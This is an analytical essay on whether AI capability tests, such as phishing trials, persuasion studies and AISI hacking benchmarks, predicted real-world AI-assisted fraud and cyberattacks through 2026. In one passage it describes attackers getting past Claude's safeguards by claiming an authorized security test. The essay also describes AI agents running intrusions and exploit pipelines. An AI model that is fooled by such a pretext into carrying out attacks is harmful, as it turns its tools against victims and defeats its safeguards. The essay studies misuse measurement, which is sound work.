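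Most of the recorded activity was preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from machine to machine inside a breached network. These counts don't measure how often AI-assisted intrusions get that far, because Anthropic observes only the steps for which someone asks its model, Claude, for help. An intruder could write malware with Claude and do the rest with ordinary tools. If Anthropic closed an account while its owner was still writing malware, the record omits anything the owner later did elsewhere.

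The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of those Anthropic banned during the year. Guru and colleagues chose them because they had enough detail to map. Someone who worked with Claude for weeks leaves more to map than someone banned after one blunt request, so the sample probably overrepresents long, elaborate operations. It also excludes people who avoided detection and people who used only another company's model. The study doesn't establish how close the 67.3% for these accounts is to the share among AI-assisted attackers in general.

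Anthropic also found that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison group without AI. Claude also assigned the skill grades, based on each user's prompts and use of tools.

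### A score that adds up different things

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, R, by adding three numbers:

R = T + V + I

Threat (T) is worth up to 35 points and reflects the user's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about them. Vulnerability (V) is also worth up to 35. Despite its name, it measures how far the model can enable the harm the user asked for and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest for interface risk. Impact (I) is worth up to 30 and combines scores from Anthropic's automated classifiers with investigators' judgments of the actual or potential consequences.

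Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent (T = 25) gets Claude to write working malware (V = 30), and no victim is known (I = 0). Multiplication gives a score of zero. Addition gives 55, so defenders can still notice the case while there may be time to prevent an attack. Multiplication would also give zero for a novice who produces a dangerous program by accident, with no criminal intent, while addition would not. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result of adding, the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

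This is a sensible way to set priorities for investigators, but it makes the score unsuitable for validating a capability evaluation. Suppose a developer releases a model that does better on a hacking test, but the same criminals make the same requests and their victims suffer the same losses. Because the new model could help the criminals more, V rises from 15 to 25 for every account, and the average risk score rises by 10. The test result and the risk score rise together because both include what the model can do, so the test seems to have predicted a rise in harm that didn't happen. Validating the test would require a measure of damage that excludes the model's abilities. The impact points alone would be unsuitable because they include potential consequences as well as actual ones.

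Guru and colleagues recognized a similar problem with technical skill. Before testing whether skilled users were riskier, they removed skill from the score. The correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28. Removing skill also hardly changed the order of the accounts (rank correlation 0.96), so the ranking doesn't depend much on Claude's grading of skill. It could still depend heavily on the model's contribution, which is a separate component of the score.

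The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But they also describe it as one of the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring", so the scoring method may have produced part of the gap. The score does separate some cases that a count of techniques would not. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, although it used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk accounts.

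### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Two other explanations also fit. Anthropic released more capable models during the year, which could have raised the vulnerability points without any change in the users. The mix of accounts in the sample could also have changed. Suppose, for example, that the first half had 400 accounts, of which 134 (33.5%) were medium risk or higher. In the second half, quicker automated bans stop 160 of the low-risk users before they leave enough detail to map. The same 134 accounts then make up 56% of a sample of 240, even though no user has become more dangerous.

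Changes in what users asked for are better evidence, because they don't depend on the score. Between the two halves of the study, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, and its use for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware) fell 8.6%. This fits Anthropic's view that attackers are applying AI at later stages of an attack. A real shift among attackers seems likely to explain some of the rise in risk scores, although better detection of those later stages could have produced the same pattern.

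### From cases to reports

The effect of detection is easy to underestimate. A case of AI misuse enters the record only if someone detects it and then recognizes the AI's part in it:

reports = cases × share detected × share of detected cases attributed to AI

Suppose 1,000 cases of AI misuse occur in a year. Investigators detect 10% of them and attribute half of those to AI, which gives 50 reports. If they detect 20% the next year, the number of reports doubles to 100 even though misuse hasn't changed. If misuse instead doubles to 2,000 cases while detection falls to 5%, the number of reports stays at 50.

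If investigators found one in twenty cases of misuse for every model, ranking the models by reports would still put them in the right order, apart from chance. But the ranking can be wrong if detection rates differ. A developer that releases a more capable model may also monitor it more closely. If models A and B each lead to 1,000 cases, but B's developer detects twice as many, B will have twice the reports. If B also scored higher on a hacking test, the test would seem to have predicted a difference in misuse that doesn't exist. A stricter usage policy can similarly inflate a count of bans, because it prohibits more behavior.

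Investigators can also wrongly conclude that an attacker used AI. Suppose that, alongside the 1,000 AI-assisted cases, there are 10,000 intrusions without AI. Investigators detect 10% of these too, and wrongly attribute 5% of the detected ones to AI. That adds 50 false reports to the 50 true ones. A 5% error rate has this large an effect because intrusions without AI are ten times as common in this example. Even a correct attribution doesn't show that AI made a difference, since an attacker who used a chatbot to tidy up a script might have succeeded without it.

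Reports also arrive late, which makes recent models look safer than they are. Suppose 100 intrusions happen every quarter, and 30 are public by the end of that quarter, 60 by the end of the next and 90 by the end of the one after. At the end of the year, a researcher finds 90 intrusions for the second quarter, 60 for the third and 30 for the fourth. Misuse seems to have fallen by two thirds, though it hasn't changed. Researchers can correct for this if they know the usual delay, but the delay may change as attackers learn to hide or investigators improve.

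Legal deadlines shorten only part of the delay before an incident becomes public. California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered, not when it happens, and an incident that the state reviews just after its January summary could take another year to be published. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes a case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard from May 11 to July 2, 2026. Some also tried to exploit the wiki's security flaws. Four outside researchers reconstructed the activity and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In early September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but declined to say when.

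Models that anyone can download leave a larger gap in the records. Users can run them on a private computer, where no developer can read their requests or ban them. Misuse comes to light only if a victim or investigator finds traces of it, and these may not reveal which model was used. If half the people a developer bans switch to a downloadable model, their misuse continues but no longer appears in the developer's records. Comparing reports of misuse between the two kinds of model would then make the downloadable one look safer because nobody is monitoring it.

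A count of misuse is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which misuse could have occurred. Suppose model A has 10 million users and 50 reports, and model B has 40 million users and 100 reports. B has twice as many reports but half the rate, at 2.5 per million users compared with 5 for A. The total is useful for estimating how much harm B does, but a capability evaluation should predict something closer to the rate. Users are still a crude measure of exposure, since most of them would never attempt a crime. A better denominator would be the number of people who tried to misuse each model, including those who gave up, but nobody has that number. Guru and colleagues report neither how many accounts Anthropic banned in total nor how many were in use, so readers cannot calculate any rate from their 832 accounts.

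## Did fraud grow as tests of AI-written deception suggested?

Fraud is a natural place to test the first link, because police and industry groups had been counting it for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI lets criminals write convincing messages for almost nothing, phishing should have risen since then.

The prediction that fraud would grow is loose because the tests of AI-written deception came with no forecast of how much phishing would increase or by when. Without a count of the frauds committed with each model, the records can only show whether fraud changed as models improved.

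### What the trials measured

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people who expected targeted marketing, most of them recruited around universities. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received an email written by human experts. Emails from an AI tool that researched each person online and wrote to them without human help also got 54%, and those from the same tool with a human checking its work got 56%. Researching and writing each email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents.

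The AI tool's emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as ordinary spam but no more than the experts' emails, so a criminal who already writes well would save time and money but get no more clicks. Each group had about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The link led to a survey, so the trial did not measure whether clicks would lead to actual losses.

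An AI-written phishing email can get more clicks than a human-written one without clearly getting more people to enter data. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent people at a large organization emails that seemed to come from inside it. In one set on a topical subject, 40 of 227 recipients clicked the link in the AI's email and 22 of 225 clicked the link in the human's. But only 15 and 12 of them, respectively, entered any data, a difference that could easily be chance. With a more commonplace subject, only one person clicked the AI's link and two clicked the human's, so the choice of subject mattered far more than who wrote the email.

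*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations, with newer models and 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer out-persuaded debaters who had since had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

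In another experiment, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new donation decision was undetectable, but that would matter little to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

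Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams as a possible misuse but didn't test them. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the typical opinion chat lasted 14 minutes, which may be longer than a stranger who texts out of the blue would get. Still, the result suggests a different prediction than the phishing trials do. If the AI's edge comes from how much it can write, frauds that take many hours of conversation should be the ones that grow. The FBI reports that the criminal groups behind most cryptocurrency investment scams currently force victims of human trafficking to hold these conversations.

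### What happened to phishing

At first, very little changed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable rise in phishing from 2022 to 2023. They also found that attacks counted by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, rose gradually until the spring of 2023 and then dropped suddenly. APWG attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web domains. Heiding and colleagues cite a rise in phishing reports to the FBI from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But if 2023 was about level with 2022, nearly all of that rise came before criminals had ChatGPT.

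The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) extends the record by two years. In the table below, business email compromise means posing as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. The last column shows the share of 2025 complaints that the FBI lists as AI-related.

| Type of fraud | Complaints 2023 | Complaints 2024 | Complaints 2025 | Losses 2023 | Losses 2025 | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
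| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | $19m | $216m | 0.4% |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | $2,947m | $3,047m | 0.5% |
| Romance and confidence | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | $653m | $929m | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | $394m | $798m | 0.8% |
| Investment | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | $4,570m | $8,649m | 6.0% |

Phishing complaints fell by more than a third in two years. The industry's count of attacks barely changed, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025 (APWG, 2026). The prediction was therefore wrong about the number of attacks, at least through 2025.

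There are signs that phishing rose in 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 1,069,681 attacks, up 10% from the previous quarter, with more in June than in any month since April 2023. But the quarterly total is still below the 1.28 million that APWG (2025) gives for the second quarter of 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) shows a steeper rise of 43% in phishing reports, from 1.54 million in February–April to 2.20 million in May–July. Both organizations work largely from web addresses, which don't show whether AI wrote the messages that linked to them.

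### Was writing the bottleneck?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda favor the explanation that writing emails never limited phishing, which also requires infrastructure and expertise. Suppose a gang can write 100 emails, set up five fake websites and empty two bank accounts a day. If AI lets it write 10,000 emails a day, it will still empty only two accounts until it finds a way to move more stolen money. On this view, the trials measured a real ability that made little difference, and attacks fell when Freenom closed because criminals were short of domains.

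The explanation is plausible, but the fall in attacks supports it less than it seems to. APWG counts each fake website as one attack, even if thousands of different links lead to it. Losing a source of free domains would lower that count however much writing mattered, and a better email that sent twice as many people to the same site would not raise it. The count could therefore stay flat even if AI had the same effect in the real world as in Heiding and colleagues' trial.

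The bottleneck can also change. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that much of the earlier research tested only the messages, not the websites behind them. If AI agents can build the websites too, writing ability may start to matter in a way it didn't in 2023, and tests of writing alone wouldn't show when this happens.

Scammers may even have a reason to avoid convincing messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to see through so that only the most susceptible people reply. If a scammer has time to correspond with 100 people, an absurd email might bring 100 replies, with ten of those people eventually paying. A convincing email might bring 1,000 replies, including 20 from people who would pay, but the scammer can answer only 100 and so collects from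 about two. If Herley is right, a test that rewards AI for fluent, believable emails measures something this kind of scammer doesn't want.

Herley's argument applies to scams that need a long correspondence, and much less to a fake login page that collects passwords by itself. It also depends on the scammer's time being limited. Software that could answer all 1,000 replies would collect money from all 20 people, and the convincing email would become the better choice. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hold that kind of conversation, so the argument explains the years just after 2022 better than it predicts the years ahead.

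### Was adoption just slow?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been taking up the new tools gradually, with the increase still to come. Improvements in the models give this some support. Heiding and colleagues report that studies from 2023 found AI needed human help to match expert phishing emails. They judged that only a quarter of a set of AI-written emails from that year needed no changes, compared with 71% in their own trial. The flat record of 2023 is therefore a test of weaker models than the ones that did so well in 2024.

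But those better models were available throughout 2025, and neither phishing complaints to the FBI nor the phishing attacks APWG counted rose much that year. The increase in the summer of 2026 could be a delayed effect of those models or the work of a few gangs. APWG reports that attempts to obtain wire transfers through business email compromise rose 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and that a single group, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching, accounted for much of the increase.

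Slow adoption by criminals could explain any lack of growth in recorded fraud, unless the people proposing that explanation say how long adoption takes. Someone who thinks criminals need two years to take up a new capability should have expected phishing to rise by late 2026, and should give up the explanation if the summer's increase fades.

### More money from fewer attacks

A count of attacks may be the wrong outcome altogether. The damage from phishing is a product of three things:

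money lost = messages sent × share of recipients who fall for it × average loss per victim

Phishing trials measure something close to the middle term, the share of recipients who fall for a message. Suppose a gang sends a million crude messages, one recipient in 1,000 falls for them, and each victim loses $1,000, for a total of $1 million. With AI, the gang sends 200,000 tailored messages instead, and one recipient in 200 falls for them. There are still 1,000 victims and $1 million in losses, although the gang sent 80% fewer messages. If it also picks richer targets who lose $3,000 each, total losses rise to $3 million.

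Criminals have a financial reason to make this switch. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimates that mass phishing is still the cheapest method, but with AI, targeted phishing costs only slightly more, and its higher success rate justifies the extra cost. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences.

The FBI's phishing figures are doubtful evidence for this story, although the totals fit it. Complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025 while losses grew more than elevenfold, so the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to about $1,130. But phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064, almost seventeenfold, while all other phishing complaints fell by half. A change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI sorts them, seems more likely than such a large difference in how phishing itself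 changed for the two groups. Among the over-60s the average loss rose by only about a third, from $1,175 to $1,602. Perhaps the 2023 total included many reports from people who had lost nothing and didn't give their age, and fewer such people reported later. That would explain much of the rise in the overall average, though not the rise in total losses.

Business email compromise is a better test of the idea because it depends heavily on a believable message, and the average loss is large enough that victims have reason to report it. Losses grew by only 3% in two years, and the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. If AI were making each fraudulent email much more lucrative, the effect should have shown up here first.

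Frauds that involve more conversation did grow. According to the totals in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, complaints rose 29% for romance fraud, 52% for investment fraud and 87% for government impersonation between 2024 and 2025, compared with 17% for all internet crime. The average loss to investment fraud was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, so the growth came from more victims, not larger losses. One would expect this if AI were doing the work of extra staff. But complaints about threats of violence more than tripled in the same year, and persuasive chatbots don't explain that. Some of the increase probably reflects a change in reporting.

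Total losses from all crimes reported to the FBI's center grew faster before criminals could have made much use of ChatGPT than they did afterward. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Because losses were already rising, their growth alongside AI capabilities since 2022 doesn't show that the tests predicted it.

Attack counts include many attempts that hurt nobody. Loss totals are closer to realized harm, but a few large thefts can move them. In 2025, 6% of the people over 60 who complained to the FBI had lost more than $100,000 each. The best check on the phishing trials would be the share of real phishing messages that succeed, because that is what the trials were meant to measure. Losses are a better measure than attack counts of how much harm AI does, as long as the categories stay the same from year to year.

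### Could the records have missed it?

In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. It has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so these don't show a trend. The FBI uses "AI related" as a tracking label, which can be added only after someone has chosen another crime type for the complaint. It thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was involved. Victims may notice that a voice was cloned, but they can't tell from a well-written email that AI wrote it. That may be why the label appears on 6% of investment complaints but only 0.4% of those about phishing, the crime that the trials studied.

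The average loss in AI-related phishing complaints was about $12,800, more than eleven times the average for all phishing complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes phishing more lucrative, because people who lose a lot have more reason to find out whether AI was involved.

Failure to recognize AI-written messages cannot explain why phishing as a whole stayed flat, however, because the FBI and APWG count attacks whether or not AI wrote them. Attacks missing from the records altogether could explain it, and there is some evidence that this happens. APWG says that email systems sometimes block people from forwarding phishing messages to it because the systems treat them as harmful. Fraud may also have moved to channels that these counts don't cover. One APWG member found that phishing by text message rose 40% in one quarter of 2026, and another recorded a 571% increase in malicious activity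 in advertisements on Meta's platforms. Some victims also don't know that they are victims. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud.

### Data that could separate the explanations

More years of the same statistics will help only a little. The FBI's next report should allow a first year-to-year comparison of AI-related complaints, but an increase could just mean that more people have learned to suspect AI.

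The internal records of scam operations would be more useful. When police raid a scam center, they may learn how many conversations each worker held, how many of the targets paid and how much. If the center started using AI during the period the records cover, they would show what changed. More conversations per worker would mean that labor had limited the number of conversations. A larger share of targets paying would support the idea that AI raises the yield, and no change in either would suggest that the persuasion experiments don't carry over to fraud. Records from a series of raids would also show whether criminals were slow to adopt the new tools.

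Comparing countries with different languages offers another test. Heiding and colleagues note that AI writes well in many languages at almost no cost. This gave criminals who work in English little help in targeting English speakers, but a great deal if they wanted to defraud people in Finland or Hungary. If writing had been a bottleneck, phishing losses should have grown faster after 2022 in countries whose languages few foreign criminals could write. Losses should have grown at about the same rate everywhere if hosting and money laundering were the real limits. Researchers could check this in national police statistics without working out which messages AI wrote, as long as each country had kept the same categories since before ChatGPT.

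## Have tests of hacking ability predicted AI-assisted attacks?

Tests of hacking ability are easier to check against real attacks than the phishing trials, which gave no date by which fraud should have grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models since 2023, and since late 2025 Anthropic, Google and the FBI have published dated accounts of attackers who used AI. If the tests are good indicators, high scores should come before the attacks they are meant to warn of, early enough for someone to act.

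### What the tests found

One of AISI's measures is the time horizon, the length of self-contained hacking problem that a model solves 80% of the time. A problem's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

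Progress then outpaced even the faster estimate, under which going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take nearly two years. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's problems that take experts 8 hours or more, on every attempt. The horizons are rough, since AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the problems, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Still, a trend that misses the next test result by this much is a poor basis for predicting when attacks might follow.

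AISI also sets puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and a later version of it finished in 6 of 10.

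The simulated network is an easy target. The model starts with access to it, nobody defends it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that could still separate the best models.

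### Which came first?

The table pairs five attacks with the closest test result for each.

| Attack | Date | Closest test result | Which came first | Same act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | September 2025 | The Last Ones completed, April 2026 | Attack, by about 7 months | Partly: people made the main decisions |
| New software flaw, probably exploited with AI help | Reported May 2026 | Expert-level puzzles solvable from April 2025 | Test, by about 13 months | Partly: the puzzles contain planted flaws |
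| Theft of thousands of login credentials in six hours | April–June 2026 | The Last Ones completed, April 2026 | About the same time | No: many quick thefts, not one deep intrusion |
| Intrusions with a tool called ARTEX | From August 2026 | The Last Ones completed, April 2026 | Test, by about 4 months | Largely, but mostly with other models |
| Flaws found and exploited with no human at those stages | Reported November 2026 | High scores on exploit benchmarks, by June 2026 | Test, by up to 5 months | Closely |

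The test came first in three of the five pairs, but the pairing relies on hindsight because nobody announced in advance which test result would signal which kind of attack. For the software flaw reported in May 2026, I could equally treat the 73% score from April 2026 as the warning, which would cut the lead from thirteen months to one.

The attack dates are also uncertain, because they depend on when someone noticed. Google found evidence of two automated operations on servers that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. More careful attackers could have done the same things months earlier.

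### How the espionage campaign came before the test result

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to run an espionage campaign that September. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* describes it as the first documented attack that an AI system orchestrated. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by convincing it that it was doing an authorized test for a legitimate security firm. People reportedly stepped in only for strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the removal of data. Guru and colleagues explain that the attackers had first built software that let Claude carry out commands itself instead of suggesting them, and that the campaign breached government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

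According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers doubt that the campaign was as successful or autonomous as Anthropic reported. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic holds the records of what Claude did. If the doubters are right, the campaign resembled The Last Ones less than it seemed to, and it is less surprising that it came before any model completed the simulation. If Anthropic is right, anyone who waited for a model to complete the simulation would have been warned seven months too late.

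A little human help can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right, independently of the others. Alone, it completes all of them in only 19% of attempts (0.95³²). If an operator can get it past one failure, it completes 52% of attempts, and if the operator can get it past two, 79%. A team can therefore use a model in real operations well before the model can finish a long test alone. The average number of steps completed is a better early warning than the first complete run, because it rises while the model still needs help.

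Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a model can break into only 2% of networks. It will nearly always fail in a test on one typical network, but a group that uses it against 200 networks can expect to get into four.

### A new flaw with signs of AI

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 11, 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. It let them skip the second login check in a popular administration tool, though they still needed a valid password. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The case is evidence of what attackers can do and intended to do, but not of actual harm.

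Google has "high confidence" that AI helped to find the flaw and exploit it. The code had textbook-style formatting, many explanatory notes, and an invented severity rating. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the rest. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. This makes it more likely that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

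The tests match this case only loosely. In a puzzle, someone has planted a weakness and the model knows there is one to find. The Last Ones doesn't fit either, because it begins after the attacker has gained access. A benchmark for finding unknown flaws in real programs would fit best, but Epoch found none that could still separate the leading models.

### From September to November 2026

In September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, Google described a criminal who broke into a company's cloud systems and set AI agents to work there, as summarized in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The agents helped to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organizations' credentials in under six hours. The same Google report said the company had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous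 pipelines" against real targets, which on its own could have made the test result look like a false alarm.

Two months later, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the evidence came from one exposed server. Software on it examined newly released patches for popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on systems that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims and a file with a note calling the project a "pilot".

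The November finding is consistent with what Google said in September, because the operation automated only particular stages, while a fully autonomous one would run from start to finish without people. But the finding also shows that the absence of reports was weak evidence, since one careless operator was enough to change what was known.

This is also the closest match between a test and an attack. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, a model receives a description of a real flaw and must write a working exploit for it. The software on the server did much the same with flaws that patches had revealed. Epoch had reported the jump in this skill by June. Help Net Security says the server was connected to several leading and locally run models but does not identify them. The benchmark may therefore have predicted the kind of attack without having been run on the model behind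 it.

The FBI's alert of November 13, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), concerns a tool with many more known victims. It describes ARTEX as free software that takes a goal in ordinary language and has AI agents carry it out. Its developer released it in July for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it by August. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

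Other figures are harder to interpret. The FBI's alert says that a compromise involving a cloud backup service gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes the alert as reporting *attempted* sign-ins to those accounts. A researcher counting realized harms could therefore count more than 2,250 using the FBI's wording, but possibly none using NDTV Profit's.

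ARTEX also provides some evidence on how much the lack of defenders in AISI's simulation matters. The FBI notes that security software blocked some of the agents' attempts to spread to central servers, which could not have happened in The Last Ones. But the FBI also says that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. An undefended test network may therefore be a fair imitation of the systems attackers look for, even though it is unlike most companies' main systems.

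### Did AI nearly triple the number of zero-days?

Most of the increase in exploited zero-days from 2025 to the first eight months of 2026 came in August. Google counted 22 that month, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives a monthly average of 11 for January to August 2026, or about 88 in total. The other seven months therefore averaged between 9 and 10.

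A month with 22 zero-days is unlikely to be pure chance. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 8 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 30,000 months. They aren't independent, though, because one group may use several new flaws in a single campaign, and a software company may reveal several at once. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that campaigns and companies' disclosure schedules can easily sway the monthly counts.

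Attacks on flaws that were already public grew more than zero-day attacks. Attackers exploited 10.5 flaws of both kinds a month in 2025 and about 18 a month in 2026. Without the zero-days, the figures are roughly 2.5 and 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn published flaws into attacks more quickly. This pattern of growth fits the tests well and is the closest thing in these records to a successful prediction. Epoch found a clear jump in exploit development and an uncertain one in discovery, and the attacks that grew most were those that require only exploit development.

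Defenders' use of AI could produce the same pattern. Companies and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and AI tools probably found many of them. Attackers can try to exploit any published flaw. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software found by a security company's AI agent. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within a week. Defenders' discoveries also change how Google classifies attacks. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw before any attacker uses it, a later attack counts as exploitation of a known flaw, but without the defender it might have been a zero-day.

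Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. If every month of 2025 had seen as many disclosures as January 2026, the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 would have been 0.21% of that year's total. The share would then have hardly changed, which suggests that attackers mainly had more flaws to choose from.

However, attackers are exploiting more flaws that Google rates as high risk. They exploited 28 in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold rise in the monthly rate. Disclosures of high-risk flaws grew less, from 131 in January to 350 in August. If Google's analysts rate a flaw higher once someone has exploited it, part of the rise in exploited flaws comes from the rating. Otherwise, the rise is better evidence than the zero-day count that attackers have become more effective.

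A test score could predict the number of attacks equally well under either explanation, but the right policy depends on which one is true. If attackers are using AI to write exploits, AI developers can reduce the harm by blocking those requests. If attackers are exploiting flaws that defenders' AI has found, blocking malicious users won't help much, and companies need to install patches faster.

The same problem affects evidence from the release of Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model so that they could secure their software. Epoch found that disclosures of serious flaws by 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may reflect spending as well as the leap in ability that the timing suggests.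 Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

### Two rising lines

Test scores and attacks have both risen since 2025. Any two series that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. For example, if AISI's time horizon doubles at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time. That logarithm then has exactly the same correlation with the number of attacks as the date does, so the test results would predict attacks no better than the date alone.

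Comparing the changes from one period to the next is a harder test. In this invented example, both series rise throughout:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 10 | 22 | 28 | 42 | 48 | 60 |
| Attacks | 100 | 104 | 118 | 122 | 136 | 140 |

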